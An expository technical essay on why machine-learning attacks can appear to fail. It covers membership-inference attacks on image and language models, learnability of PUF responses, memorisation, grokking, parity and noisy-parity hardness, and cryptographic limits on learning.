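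The simple attack uses a low loss as the sign of a training image. It fails because many images are so easy that the model has a low loss on them whether or not it was trained on them. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, the attack was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it correctly identified every image as being outside the training set. The attack was mostly good at recognising images that the model had not been trained on, which is usually less of a threat to privacy.

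The researchers' own method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), accounts for the difficulty of each image. The attacker trains many similar models on random halves of the data, so each image is in half of the training sets. For each image, the attacker fits one bell curve to the confidence of the models trained on it and another to the confidence of the rest, then calculates which curve better fits the target model's confidence. LiRA was 63.8% accurate and found 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, it would correctly flag about 2,100 members and wrongly flag 25 non-members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that experts still widely regard LiRA as the best attack of its type at very low false-positive rates.

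Even the true-positive rate is an average over records. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives the example of a "defence" that publishes whether one particular person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy, but in a data set of many thousands, one exposed member barely changes the true-positive rate, and adding more people would make the defence look even better.

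One experiment ran the membership-inference attack LiRA on 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured its success separately for each image. Across all images, the attack found 4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For the most vulnerable image, it detected membership 99.9% of the time at the same false-positive rate. About 10,000 of the models had trained on that image and 10,000 had not, so luck can't explain the difference. The most vulnerable images tended to be mislabelled, such as people labelled "truck", or unusual, such as a boat on land.

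Few evaluators can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues suggest planting several hundred records that resemble the most vulnerable ones and measuring the attack's success only on those. They tested five defences this way, using 64 models for each and adapting the attack where necessary. True-positive rates on the planted images were between 2 and more than 50 times as high as on randomly chosen ones. The attack found 72.2% of the planted images under a defence that had looked like one of the most private of the five. That defence trains the released model only on synthetic images, generated with the help of another model trained on the real ones.

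CIFAR-10 already contains wrongly labelled and unusual images, and its most exposed image was not planted. Planted records could exaggerate the danger if the real data contained nothing like them. The developer's claim determines whether the average or the worst case is the right measure. One exposed record disproves a claim that everyone is protected, but not a claim that few people's data leak. Differential privacy, discussed later, is a mathematical guarantee of protection for everyone.

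### Near-chance results on language models

The same question arises for language models, whose training data may include private or copyrighted text. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on the Pythia models. These models have between 160 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public text collection. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, except on code from GitHub. The best attack on the largest model scored 0.558 on a sample of the whole collection.

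These low scores had several possible explanations. The models had seen most of their training text only about once, so they may have memorised little of it. Membership was also hard to define, because 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia texts outside the training set also occurred inside it. The attacks also used fairly little compute. Duan and colleagues note that LiRA requires training many copies of a model, which is often infeasible for large language models.

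In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this last explanation by training more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They used 128 models as references in each attack. LiRA reached AUCs between 0.547 and 0.699 against models trained for one pass over the amount of text usually recommended for their size. After ten passes through the data, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model was 0.797.

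A stronger attack did find a signal, though a limited one. The two studies used different models and texts, so we can't attribute the gap between their scores to the attacks alone. But Hayes and colleagues also varied the strength of the attack on a single model. Going from one reference model to eight raised the AUC by 13.3%, while going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%. Weak attacks explain part of the earlier failure, and adding more reference models would probably not help much.

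An AUC is an average too, so the attack's most confident guesses also matter. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data of the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance. More than a quarter of these guesses were therefore wrong, whereas only about one in 85 accusations made by the attack on the image classifier would be false. Finding a member also didn't make its text recoverable in practice. Even for the most exposed of the 713, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce a passage of 50 word pieces. These results are reassuring for models of this size trained in this way, but they don't show that every text is safe. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) also treats membership as a separate test for each record.

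### When a small advantage is harmless

A PUF used for authentication can tolerate much more accurate predictions. The verifier sends new challenges each time, so the attacker can't keep guessing at the same response, and guessing a few bits correctly is not enough to pass.

Suppose a verifier sends four random challenges to a PUF with 32-bit responses and accepts the device if at least 103 of the 128 bits (about 80%) are right. If the genuine device reproduces each bit 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it fails less than once in a thousand tries. Someone who guesses at random passes about once in a trillion tries. An attacker whose model predicts each bit with 53.27% accuracy, the best score against the resistor-capacitor PUF, passes about once in eight billion tries. That attacker is more than a hundred times as likely to pass as someone guessing, but still has almost no chance.

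This again assumes that the errors are independent. A model that predicts all 32 bits correctly for 6.5% of challenges and guesses on the rest also has an average accuracy of about 53.3%. It would pass the same check about once in 500 tries, which is a serious weakness unless the verifier limits the number of attempts. In the resistor-capacitor study, such a model would have produced about 520 exact matches among the 8,000 test responses. Acharya and colleagues found none, which rules out this danger but is only weak evidence about average accuracy.

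Which case applies depends on how the attacker can use the guesses. If they all concern one fixed secret and their errors are independent, the number of observations available matters more than the accuracy of each guess. If they concern different people, the success rate for the most exposed person at a low false-positive rate matters most. If the attacker has to answer new challenges and meet a high threshold, the chance of passing depends on the threshold, the number of attempts allowed and how the model's errors cluster. The same PUF may fall into two of these cases. If it also generates an encryption key from a few fixed challenges, an attacker who guesses each key bit from power measurements with 51% accuracy could eventually recover the key, although the same accuracy would be useless for impersonating the device.

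## What perfect training accuracy and chance-level test accuracy diagnose

Acharya and colleagues consider a PUF strongly resistant to machine learning if even a model with 100% training accuracy scores close to 50% on the test set. All five of their learners got such scores, probably because they memorised their training examples. But a model that memorises can get the same scores whether the device's responses have no pattern or have one that the model missed.

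### What a perfect training score shows

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) measured how much neural networks can memorise. It replaced every label in standard collections of photographs with a random one, so that a frog might be labelled a truck and there was no pattern left to learn. The networks still fitted the random labels, with the same settings as for the true labels and only somewhat more training time.

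The table shows three networks trained without the usual measures against overfitting, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Network and data | Training, real labels | Test, real labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
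| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The small Inception network had a perfect training score both when it could recognise most new images and when it had learned nothing that helped it recognise them. A perfect training score therefore shows only that a network has enough capacity to store its examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses the open question of why networks with that much capacity still generalise well on natural data.

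Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any outputs assigned to n examples with d inputs each. The resistor-capacitor study used 56,000 training challenges of 32 bits, so 112,032 weights would be enough to store one response bit for every challenge, and about 3.6 million would be enough for all 32. The study's ordinary neural network had about 13 million, so its perfect training score is unsurprising, whatever the responses were.

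A high training score is stronger evidence that a model's formula is right when the model has few parameters. The standard model of a 64-stage arbiter PUF has only 65, too few to memorise thousands of unrelated bits. If it fits thousands of challenge-response pairs well, its formula is probably right.

### What a memoriser scores on new challenges

As calculated earlier, a model that answers new challenges by repeating unrelated stored responses should score about 50.5% on this device. The decision tree scored 50.37% on the validation set, which is within two standard errors of that even if every bit is treated as independent. Its test score of 50.06% is further from 50.5%, but within one standard error if each response is treated as a single observation.

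The tree reached 100% training accuracy at a depth of 15 questions. A tree of that depth has at most 32,768 end points, and with that many, each would hold fewer than two training challenges on average, so the tree is close to a lookup table. Such a tree would score about 50.5% on a device that outputs random bits with this bias. It would also do no better than chance on the device from the earlier example, which outputs 1 whenever the challenge contains an odd number of 1s, because 15 questions leave at least 17 challenge bits unexamined, and these can make the total odd or even. The tree's score therefore can't be used to tell noise from a simple rule of this kind.

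The scores of the other four learners are harder to explain by memorisation alone. Acharya and colleagues report how often each learner predicted a 1. If the predictions were unrelated to the challenges, these frequencies would give scores between 50.4% and 50.8%, but the actual test scores were between 50.97% and 53.27%. For three of the learners the excess is at most 1.3 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from luck if the bits of a response tend to be right or wrong together.

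For the gradient-boosted network, the excess is 2.8 points, or five standard errors even if each response counts only once. The study's conclusion puts the entropy of the predictions near 1, but its detailed results give an average of 0.67 for this network, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Learning the different biases of the bit positions, one explanation suggested earlier, could add only about half a point, because the published entropies imply that every position was 1 between about 52% and 57% of the time. Unless the published figures come from different runs, the network may have found a weak relationship between challenges and responses.

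### When the pattern appears late

A network can also memorise its training examples, stay at chance on new ones for a long time, and then learn the rule. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports this in small transformers, the type of network used in language models, trained on arithmetic with remainders. One task was division modulo 97, where a/b is the number c, from 0 to 96, for which b × c leaves the same remainder as a when divided by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn the arithmetic from examples.

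There are 9,312 such equations, and the researchers trained the network on half of them. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps (adjustments of the weights). Accuracy on the other half showed very little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. Someone who stopped at 50,000 steps would have trained for more than fifty times as long as memorisation took, and could still have concluded that the rule was unlearnable. The researchers called this delayed learning grokking.

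Later studies found that the delay depends strongly on the amount of data. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained simple networks on similar tasks in 384 configurations. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 learned the rule within 150,000 steps. The delay after memorisation ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000. Doubling the data cut the time to learn the rule by a factor of about four, while doubling the width of the network cut it by a factor of only 1.2.

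*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network needs larger weights to memorise more examples, but not to apply a general rule to more examples. With weight decay, training should therefore favour the rule once the data exceed a critical size. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had already learned a rule perfectly and continuing to train them on a small part of the data. When that part was below a certain size, the networks lost the rule and their test accuracy fell sharply to almost zero.

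Weight decay also affects the delay. In Kataria's experiments, nearly all runs with strong weight decay learned the rule, compared with fewer than 60% of runs with the weakest. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved for a simple linear model that reducing weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long. But Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, showed that grokking can happen without weight decay, and that too much can prevent a model from reaching a given accuracy.

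Gning and Dohmatob's model also shows how learning can fail completely on an easy problem. Each example has one weak feature whose sign always matches the correct answer, along with many unrelated random features. If there are more random features than training examples, the classifier can fit every training answer using chance correlations with the random features. Training then settles on a solution that ignores the useful feature, and test accuracy ends at 50%. With fewer random features than examples, the classifier can learn the useful feature, sometimes after a long delay.

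Power and colleagues trained networks to calculate x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. The networks failed to learn the formula within 100,000 steps, even when they trained on 95% of all cases. The researchers write, "To such a model, the data is effectively random." Because the formula is short and exact, the data is effectively random only relative to the learner, and another learner might find the rule.

Grokking is not a strong reason to think that longer training would have broken the resistor-capacitor PUF. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that it occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets and that attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, did produce it on images, language and molecules, but Jeffares and van der Schaar note that such demonstrations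 start from unusually large weights. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found it in linear regression and other models that aren't neural networks. These studies show that perfect training accuracy and chance-level test accuracy don't rule out a learnable pattern, but they don't measure how often a particular kind of device has one.

### Changing the amount of data and training

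A learning curve shows how test accuracy changes with the amount of training data. If the curve rises steadily above the proper baseline, the learner is finding a pattern, even if its best accuracy is still low. An analyst can then estimate how much data a successful attack would need.

A flat curve is harder to interpret, because accuracy can jump suddenly once there is enough data. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a tiny transformer to calculate ab + cd modulo 10 for digits a, b, c and d, which gives 10,000 possible inputs. With about 800 training examples, none of ten runs learned the rule. With 2,000, four did, and with 3,000, all ten did. Up to 800 examples, the network had appeared too small to learn the task. Attacks on XOR arbiter PUFs also have data thresholds, as discussed later.

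Each point on a learning curve should come from several runs with different random starting conditions, because one failed run near a threshold is a poor predictor of whether the next will succeed. Ootani's early single runs seemed to show that using a graphics processor stopped the network from learning, but the effect disappeared when Ootani compared many runs.

Researchers should also record validation accuracy throughout training, because a learner may find part of a pattern and then lose it as it memorises. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with weight decay as the only safeguard against overfitting, its test accuracy peaked at 72.57% and ended at 67.18%. They found no such decline on CIFAR-10.

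Acharya and colleagues mention that a few of their models had higher or lower validation scores early in training, but they discount these changes because they didn't last. An early rise could still matter, since an attacker can stop training at the best point and keep that model. The rise could also be luck, and testing that model once on fresh challenges would help rule that out.

Stopping early can reveal a pattern that the learner would lose with more training, and training for much longer can reveal one that it learns late. If test accuracy stays at chance throughout, both of these explanations for the failure become less likely, but a learner unsuited to the device would give the same result.

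### Comparing real responses with shuffled ones

Training on shuffled responses can also show whether a learner has found a real relationship between challenges and responses. The researcher trains the same learner, with the same settings, on the real responses and on several shuffled versions. If training on the real responses gives higher accuracy on new challenges, by more than the variation between shuffles, the learner has found such a relationship. This would be a good test of the gradient-boosted network's unexplained 2.8 points.

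How training proceeds can be informative even when the test scores are the same. Zhang and colleagues found that networks took longer to fit their training data as the share of random labels increased. If a learner consistently fits real responses faster than shuffled ones, it is probably using some regularity in the real ones. For the decision tree, one could compare the depth needed for perfect training accuracy on real and shuffled responses. At a depth of 15, some leaves must hold several training challenges that all have the same response, and it would be useful to know whether this is equally achievable with shuffled responses.

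How quickly a network memorises may also affect whether it learns the rule. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long transformers of different sizes took to learn modular division and how long they took to memorise the same amount of random data. Small networks often learned the rule without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the examples. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than learning the rule. This suggests trying a smaller network after a large one fails, although Song and Ye did not test PUFs.

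If a learner behaves identically on real and shuffled responses, it has found no regularity in the real ones. This result applies only to that learner, with that amount of data and training. A network that fails to learn x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 could also behave identically on real and shuffled answers, even though the real answers follow an exact formula.

### Measuring the same challenge twice

Repeated measurements can distinguish a complicated response from a noisy one, which none of these comparisons can do. If the device gives the same response to a challenge every time, its responses depend on the challenge in some way, even if no model has learned the relationship. If the responses change between readings, part of each response is noise that no model could predict.

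*Arbiter PUF* (2025) defines reliability as 100% minus the average percentage of response bits that change between readings. This sets an upper limit on the accuracy of any model, called the noise ceiling. Suppose every bit has a usual value and differs from it with probability e, independently at each reading. Then

agreement between two readings = (1 − e)² + e²

best possible accuracy = 1 − e

If noise affects every bit equally and two readings agree 90% of the time, each reading has an error rate of about 5.3%, and a perfect model would score 94.7%. If a fifth of the bits are coin flips and the rest never change, two readings still agree 90% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is 90%. Other distributions of noise give a ceiling between these two values.

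*Optimized RC-PUF Design for IoT Security* reported agreement above 90% for the earlier version of the resistor-capacitor PUF. If the new version is equally reliable, noise can't explain test scores near 50%. But Acharya and colleagues cite that earlier work for reliability and give no repeated measurements for the new data. They also call the responses "stable" but the mapping "non-deterministic", so readers can't tell how much of the failure is due to noise.

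If the device is noisy, a model must memorise errors to get a perfect training score. With an error rate of 5.3%, a model that had learned the device's rule exactly would score about 94.7% on its training data, because some of the recorded responses would be wrong. Acharya and colleagues trained each learner to 100% to make sure that it had learned the CRPs well, but on a noisy device this leads the learner to memorise errors.

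A network can still learn a pattern from moderately noisy data. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks memorised the wrong ones but still learned from the rest, and test accuracy declined gradually as the share of random labels grew. Power and colleagues similarly found that up to 1,000 wrong answers in the training data made little difference to how well their networks learned a rule.

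A device whose responses were pure noise would fail its owner's check. If 55% of its responses were 1s, two readings of the same challenge would agree 50.5% of the time, the same as the memoriser's score.

Less extreme noise also makes authentication unreliable. Suppose a device matches its recorded responses on 60% of bits, and a verifier checks 128 bits. On average, the genuine device gets about 77 right, and someone guessing at random gets 64. If the verifier requires 71, it rejects the genuine device about one time in eight and accepts the guesser about as often. Checking ten times as many bits would reduce both error rates to less than one in 5,000, but each authentication would use up more challenges.

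Designers can sometimes make a PUF's responses less predictable by accepting more noise. If the earlier resistor-capacitor PUF had used a less significant bit of the voltage reading, its responses would have been harder for a learner to predict, but small voltage fluctuations would also have flipped them more often. If designers compared the bits only by how badly learners predicted them, the noisiest bit would look the most secure.

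## Could these learners have found the pattern?

The device from the earlier example outputs 1 whenever the challenge contains an odd number of 1s, a function called parity. Parity is harder to learn if only a secret subset of the positions counts, and the response is the XOR of the bits in that subset. With 32-bit challenges there are 2³² possible subsets, about 4.3 billion. An attacker who finds the right one can predict every response.

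### Why neural networks fail on parity

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. At each step, the learner calculates how a small change to each weight would change the average error (the gradient), then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network this way on parities of randomly chosen subsets. Its hidden layer was ten times as wide as the input, enough to represent any parity exactly. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the researchers added input bits, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than guessing.

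The reason is that a nearly correct subset is no more accurate than a completely wrong one. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. For example, the XOR of the first two bits agrees with the XOR of the first three only when the third bit is 0. Small improvements in the weights therefore bring almost no reduction in error that would point towards the right subset. For parities of d bits, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that

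variance of the gradient ≤ G² / 2ᵈ

The variance measures how much the gradient differs from one secret subset to another, and G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. With 32 bits, the typical difference is at most G/65,536. The resistor-capacitor study used 56,000 training examples. By a rough calculation, a gradient estimated from that many examples has a sampling error of about G/240, hundreds of times as large as the difference. The bound holds for every network architecture, so a wider or deeper network would not solve the problem.

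### The same problem as a set of equations

Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the secret subset and 0 if it doesn't. Each CRP then gives an equation in which only the s's are unknown:

response = c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + c₃₂s₃₂ (mod 2)

Suppose there are three positions, and the challenges 110, 011 and 111 give the responses 1, 1 and 0. The equations are s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Subtracting the first from the third gives s₃ = 1, because −1 and 1 are the same modulo 2. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the subset contains the first and third positions.

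*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* describes Gaussian elimination as the standard way to learn parity from noise-free data. For 32 positions, it needs 32 independent equations. Some random challenges repeat information from others, but 42 are enough more than 99.9% of the time. A neural network with 56,000 examples would probably still do no better than chance. An ordinary computer could also test all 4.3 billion subsets of the positions against the same 42 challenge-response pairs, so the network's failure doesn't mean the secret is too large to find.

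### Learning from averages

*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) introduced a model of learning that explains the difference. A statistical-query learner can only query how often random examples have some property, such as "the first two bits are equal and the response is 1", without access to the individual examples. Each answer is accurate to within a tolerance τ, and answering one query from data takes roughly 1/τ² examples. Kearns found that almost every class of functions then known to be efficiently learnable could be learned this way, and proved that parity was an exception.

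*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains this intuitively. Different parities are uncorrelated, so a single query can test only about 1/τ² of them, where τ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, that is 10,000 of the 4.3 billion parities, so a learner would need about 430,000 well-chosen queries to cover them all. Each extra challenge bit doubles that number. Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it combines individual examples exactly instead of averaging over them.

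Gradient descent depends on averages. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) explains that it counts as a statistical-query method when it uses all the training data at each step. Other researchers have extended the result to training on small batches, within limits on batch size and numerical precision. Decision-tree training also uses averages, because it selects each question by how well the answers separate the 1s from the 0s. If the secret subset has at least two positions, the response is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of any single bit, so no first question looks better than another.

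All five learners in the resistor-capacitor study use neural networks or decision trees. On a parity device they would probably all fail for the same reason, so five failures would be little more informative than one. A panel of learners is more useful if some of them work in a fundamentally different way.

Parity is much easier to learn when the subset is small. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that the number of queries a statistical-query learner needs to find k positions among d grows as dᵏ. There are only 4,960 ways to choose three positions out of 32, but about 600 million ways to choose 16. According to *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), Barak and colleagues showed that gradient descent can learn parities of a few bits after a long period without visible progress, much as in grokking.

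### When noise makes parity hard

Gaussian elimination works by adding equations together, which also combines their errors. If each response is wrong with probability η, Blum and colleagues show that the sum of s responses is correct with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)ˢ / 2

Predicting a new response on a 32-bit device takes a sum of about 16 known ones. With an error rate of 5.3%, the result is right about 58% of the time. On a 256-bit device, the sum has about 128 terms and the advantage over guessing is less than one in a million.

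Finding the subset from noisy responses is called learning parity with noise (LPN). Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, describe its hardness as a foundational assumption in cryptography. The best known algorithms take time that grows exponentially with ηn, where η is the error rate and n is the number of positions, or only slightly less than exponentially with n if a vast number of examples is available. The problem is hard only when n is large and there is enough noise. With 32 positions and an error rate of 5.3%, a set of 32 responses contains no errors about one time in six, so repeating the elimination on a few different sets would usually be enough to find the subset.

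### Changing how the learner sees the challenge

The arbiter PUF shows how much the input representation, the form in which a learner receives the data, can matter. The problem is linear in the Φ's, but each Φ is a parity of challenge bits, so a learner given only the raw bits has to discover these parities as well as the weights. Researchers therefore usually calculate the Φ's before training.

In *A Permutation Challenge Input Interface for Arbiter PUF Variants* (2022), Zhuang, Li and Mursi observed that every successful machine-learning attack used such a transformation, and they designed a defence to disrupt it. Fixed wiring rearranges some of the challenge bits before they reach the PUF. Their neural network calculated the Φ's from the bits in their original order, so its values no longer matched those in the circuit. The table shows the results for simulated 64-stage PUFs, with ranges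 covering different wiring patterns.

| Device | CRPs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter PUF | 1,000 | 98% |
| Arbiter PUF with rearranged challenge | 10 million | 61–75% |
| XOR arbiter PUF, three chains | 6,000 | 98% |
| XOR arbiter PUF, three chains, with rearranged challenge | 10 million | 63–74% |

The arbiter PUF behind the wiring still has only 65 unknown numbers. Even with ten thousand times as much data, the network could not make up for the wrong Φ's, which shows how much the attack depended on its input representation. Zhuang and colleagues want exponentially many possible arrangements so that attackers can't try them all, so the defence relies on keeping the arrangement secret.

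Zhuang and colleagues also argue from theory that rearranging the bits turns the boundary between the two responses into a polynomial of higher degree, and that such polynomials are generally harder to approximate. But a high degree doesn't always make a function hard to learn. If bits are written as +1 and −1, the parity of 16 bits is a polynomial of degree 16, yet linear algebra can find it from a few dozen examples. Zhuang and colleagues accept that degree alone doesn't guarantee security and rely on experiments to settle the matter, but those experiments used only one type of neural network.

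Information about intermediate steps can also make a problem learnable. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small images, each containing a sloping line, and asked for the parity of the slopes. As they added images, a network trained only on the final answer learned more slowly, and eventually made no visible progress in 20,000 steps. A network that was also told the slope in each image learned much faster, with only 2,500 steps of training. An XOR arbiter PUF likewise hides the outputs of its individual chains and reveals only their XOR.

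Similar problems arise in cryptography. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws in published constructions and found eight that failed at their stated parameters or did not meet their stated claims. One of the two recurring causes was that the input representation or a public algebraic step exposed or erased a relation the construction had to hide.

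### What a proof assumes about the attacker

Designers sometimes support a security claim with a theorem about learning instead of an experiment. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning-based Adversary Modeling for Hardware Systems*, Ganji, Amir and colleagues (2020) show that these theorems also depend on the choice of learner and on what the attacker can do. They use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a learner must find, with high probability, a function whose error rate is below a chosen limit ε. The standard definition requires this for any distribution of examples.

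An earlier theorem about XOR arbiter PUFs, which had attracted a lot of attention from designers, gives a number of CRPs that is enough for a perceptron to learn one. The perceptron is an algorithm that adjusts a flat boundary each time it makes a mistake. The number of CRPs grows so quickly with the number of chains, k, that learning soon looks infeasible, but the theorem covers only this algorithm. Ganji and colleagues compared it with results for other settings, where n is the number of stages.

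| Learner | Challenges the attacker sees | CRPs sufficient for learning, main term |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Random, from any distribution | (n + 1)ᵏ |
| Any, with no limit on computing time | Uniformly random | k(n + 1)(1 + ln(kn + k)) |
| Low-degree algorithm | Uniformly random | n to a power proportional to k²/ε² |
| Polynomial-learning algorithm | Chosen by the attacker | Polynomial in n for up to about log n chains |

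For 64 stages and six chains, the main term is about 75 billion in the first row and 2,700 in the second. The large amount of data the perceptron needs is therefore not a property of the PUF. An attack may still be impractical, because finding a function that fits the data could take too long.

The distribution of challenges can make a similar difference. Ganji and colleagues give an example from logic locking, a way of protecting chip designs by adding gates that only work properly with a secret key. Learning circuits with a fixed number of layers takes nearly exponential time if the learner must succeed on every input distribution, but a known algorithm takes only slightly more than polynomial time if the inputs are uniformly random. A proof that no learner succeeds on every distribution therefore doesn't rule out a successful attack using random challenges.

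Attackers may also be able to choose their challenges, which can make the pattern easier to find. For a parity device, a challenge with a single 1 reveals whether that position is in the secret subset, so 32 such challenges reveal the whole subset without any equations to solve. Ganji and colleagues prove that chosen challenges also allow efficient learning of XOR arbiter PUFs with up to about log n chains. They conclude that designs relying on this number of chains for security aren't safe against an attacker who can choose challenges.

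The last choice is the hypothesis class, the set of functions the learner can output. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) describes the case of formulas that have two groups of conditions and output 1 if every condition in at least one group holds. Learning these formulas is NP-hard, and so probably infeasible, if the learner must output a formula of the same form, but an efficient algorithm exists if it may output other kinds of function.

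Ganji and colleagues found a practical example in the bistable-ring PUF, a ring of logic gates that can settle into either of two stable states. The challenge selects which gates are used. Researchers don't have an exact mathematical model of it. In an earlier study, the accuracy of linear models levelled off at about 95%, however many CRPs they were trained on.

To find out whether the linear representation was the problem, Ganji and colleagues measured PUFs on a reprogrammable chip. They used only stable responses, so noise could not explain any errors. They built a linear approximation of each PUF and tested how well a perceptron trained on it could predict the real responses. When they increased the number of CRPs from 1,000 to 10,000, accuracy rose only from 92.6% to 93.7% for the 64-bit device and stayed at about 92% for the 32-bit one. For the 16-bit device, it rose from 72% to 89%,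 so accuracy there had not clearly levelled off.

The researchers also used a statistical test to measure how far each device was from any linear model. It indicated that every linear model would be wrong on at least half of the 64-bit device's challenges. They concluded from this result and the flat learning curves that the linear representation was wrong. The learning curves are better evidence, because the test result is hard to reconcile with a linear model that was right almost 94% of the time.

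An attack with 94% accuracy is still successful, but the same mistake could matter more on another device. If that device's responses were much further from linear, a linear model's accuracy might level off near 50%, and more data would not help.

### The same network, trained again

Even a learner with the right hypothesis class and enough data can fail because of how it was trained. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tried to remove information about authors from a system that classifies tweets. The system's encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, which another part uses to predict, for example, whether the tweet is positive or negative. They trained a third network, the adversary, to predict the author's race from the same numbers, while training the encoder to make it fail. The race labels were estimates based on location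 and wording.

The data were balanced, so chance was 50%. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, and the information appeared to be gone. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new network with the adversary's architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0% on 10,000 test tweets, about 12 standard errors above chance. On tweets not used to train the encoder, a new network reached 59.7%.

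In their other tests too, the adversary ended near 50% each time, while the new network reached between 57.3% and 63.1% for race, gender or age. Without an adversary, the figures were between 59.4% and 71.5%, so the method removed some of the information but far from all of it.

A likely reason is that the adversary had to learn while the encoder kept changing to defeat it, whereas the new network learned from a fixed encoder. Elazar and Goldberg also considered whether the encoder had removed the information only from its training examples, but new networks could recover it from those examples too.

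Stronger adversaries did not reliably help. Using five at once reduced the recovery of race from 56.0% to 54.8%. But when the researchers made the adversary for age much larger, a new network recovered age with 60.2% accuracy, slightly more than with no adversary. The large adversary's own accuracy had stayed within a percentage point of chance.

PUF designers could make a similar mistake without training an adversary. If they adjust a circuit until a particular set of learners fails, they may only have found a weakness in those learners. Training new learners on the finished device would help, especially learners that work differently from those that guided the design.

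### Functions that no efficient learner can predict

Some functions cannot be learned efficiently if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Kearns and Valiant's argument starts from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt messages of their own choosing and record each one with its encrypted version. These pairs are examples of the decryption function, so an efficient learner that could predict the original from the encrypted version would let the eavesdropper read other people's messages. If the encryption is secure, no such learner exists.

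The function is also simple in one sense, because the holder of the private key can compute it with a small circuit. Kearns and Valiant used this idea to prove that several basic classes of functions are hard to learn. They include Boolean formulas, finite automata (machines that read an input one symbol at a time with limited memory) and threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which resemble simple neural networks. An efficient learner for any of these classes would break the RSA encryption system and solve two related problems in number theory, including factoring certain large numbers. This holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing, as in the next-bit test, and can give its hypothesis in any form that can be computed efficiently.

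These theorems rule out a learner that succeeds on every function in the class and every distribution of examples. They don't show that a particular function is hard to learn. Noise-free parities are easy to learn even though they are Boolean formulas. An XOR arbiter PUF is a threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers, and attackers have modelled versions with several chains. A designer therefore can't claim that a PUF is secure just because it belongs to one of these classes, and would have to show that predicting this kind of PUF, on the challenges an attacker will face, is as hard as breaking the encryption.

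The assumptions could be wrong. A large enough quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, so Kearns and Valiant's results apply only to learners on ordinary computers. Lattice-based encryption was meant to resist quantum computers too. But NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) describes an attack on it that surprised experts, although they saw no immediate risk to the public. Aggarwal and colleagues note that there is less theoretical support for the hardness of learning parity with noise than for that of the corresponding lattice problem.

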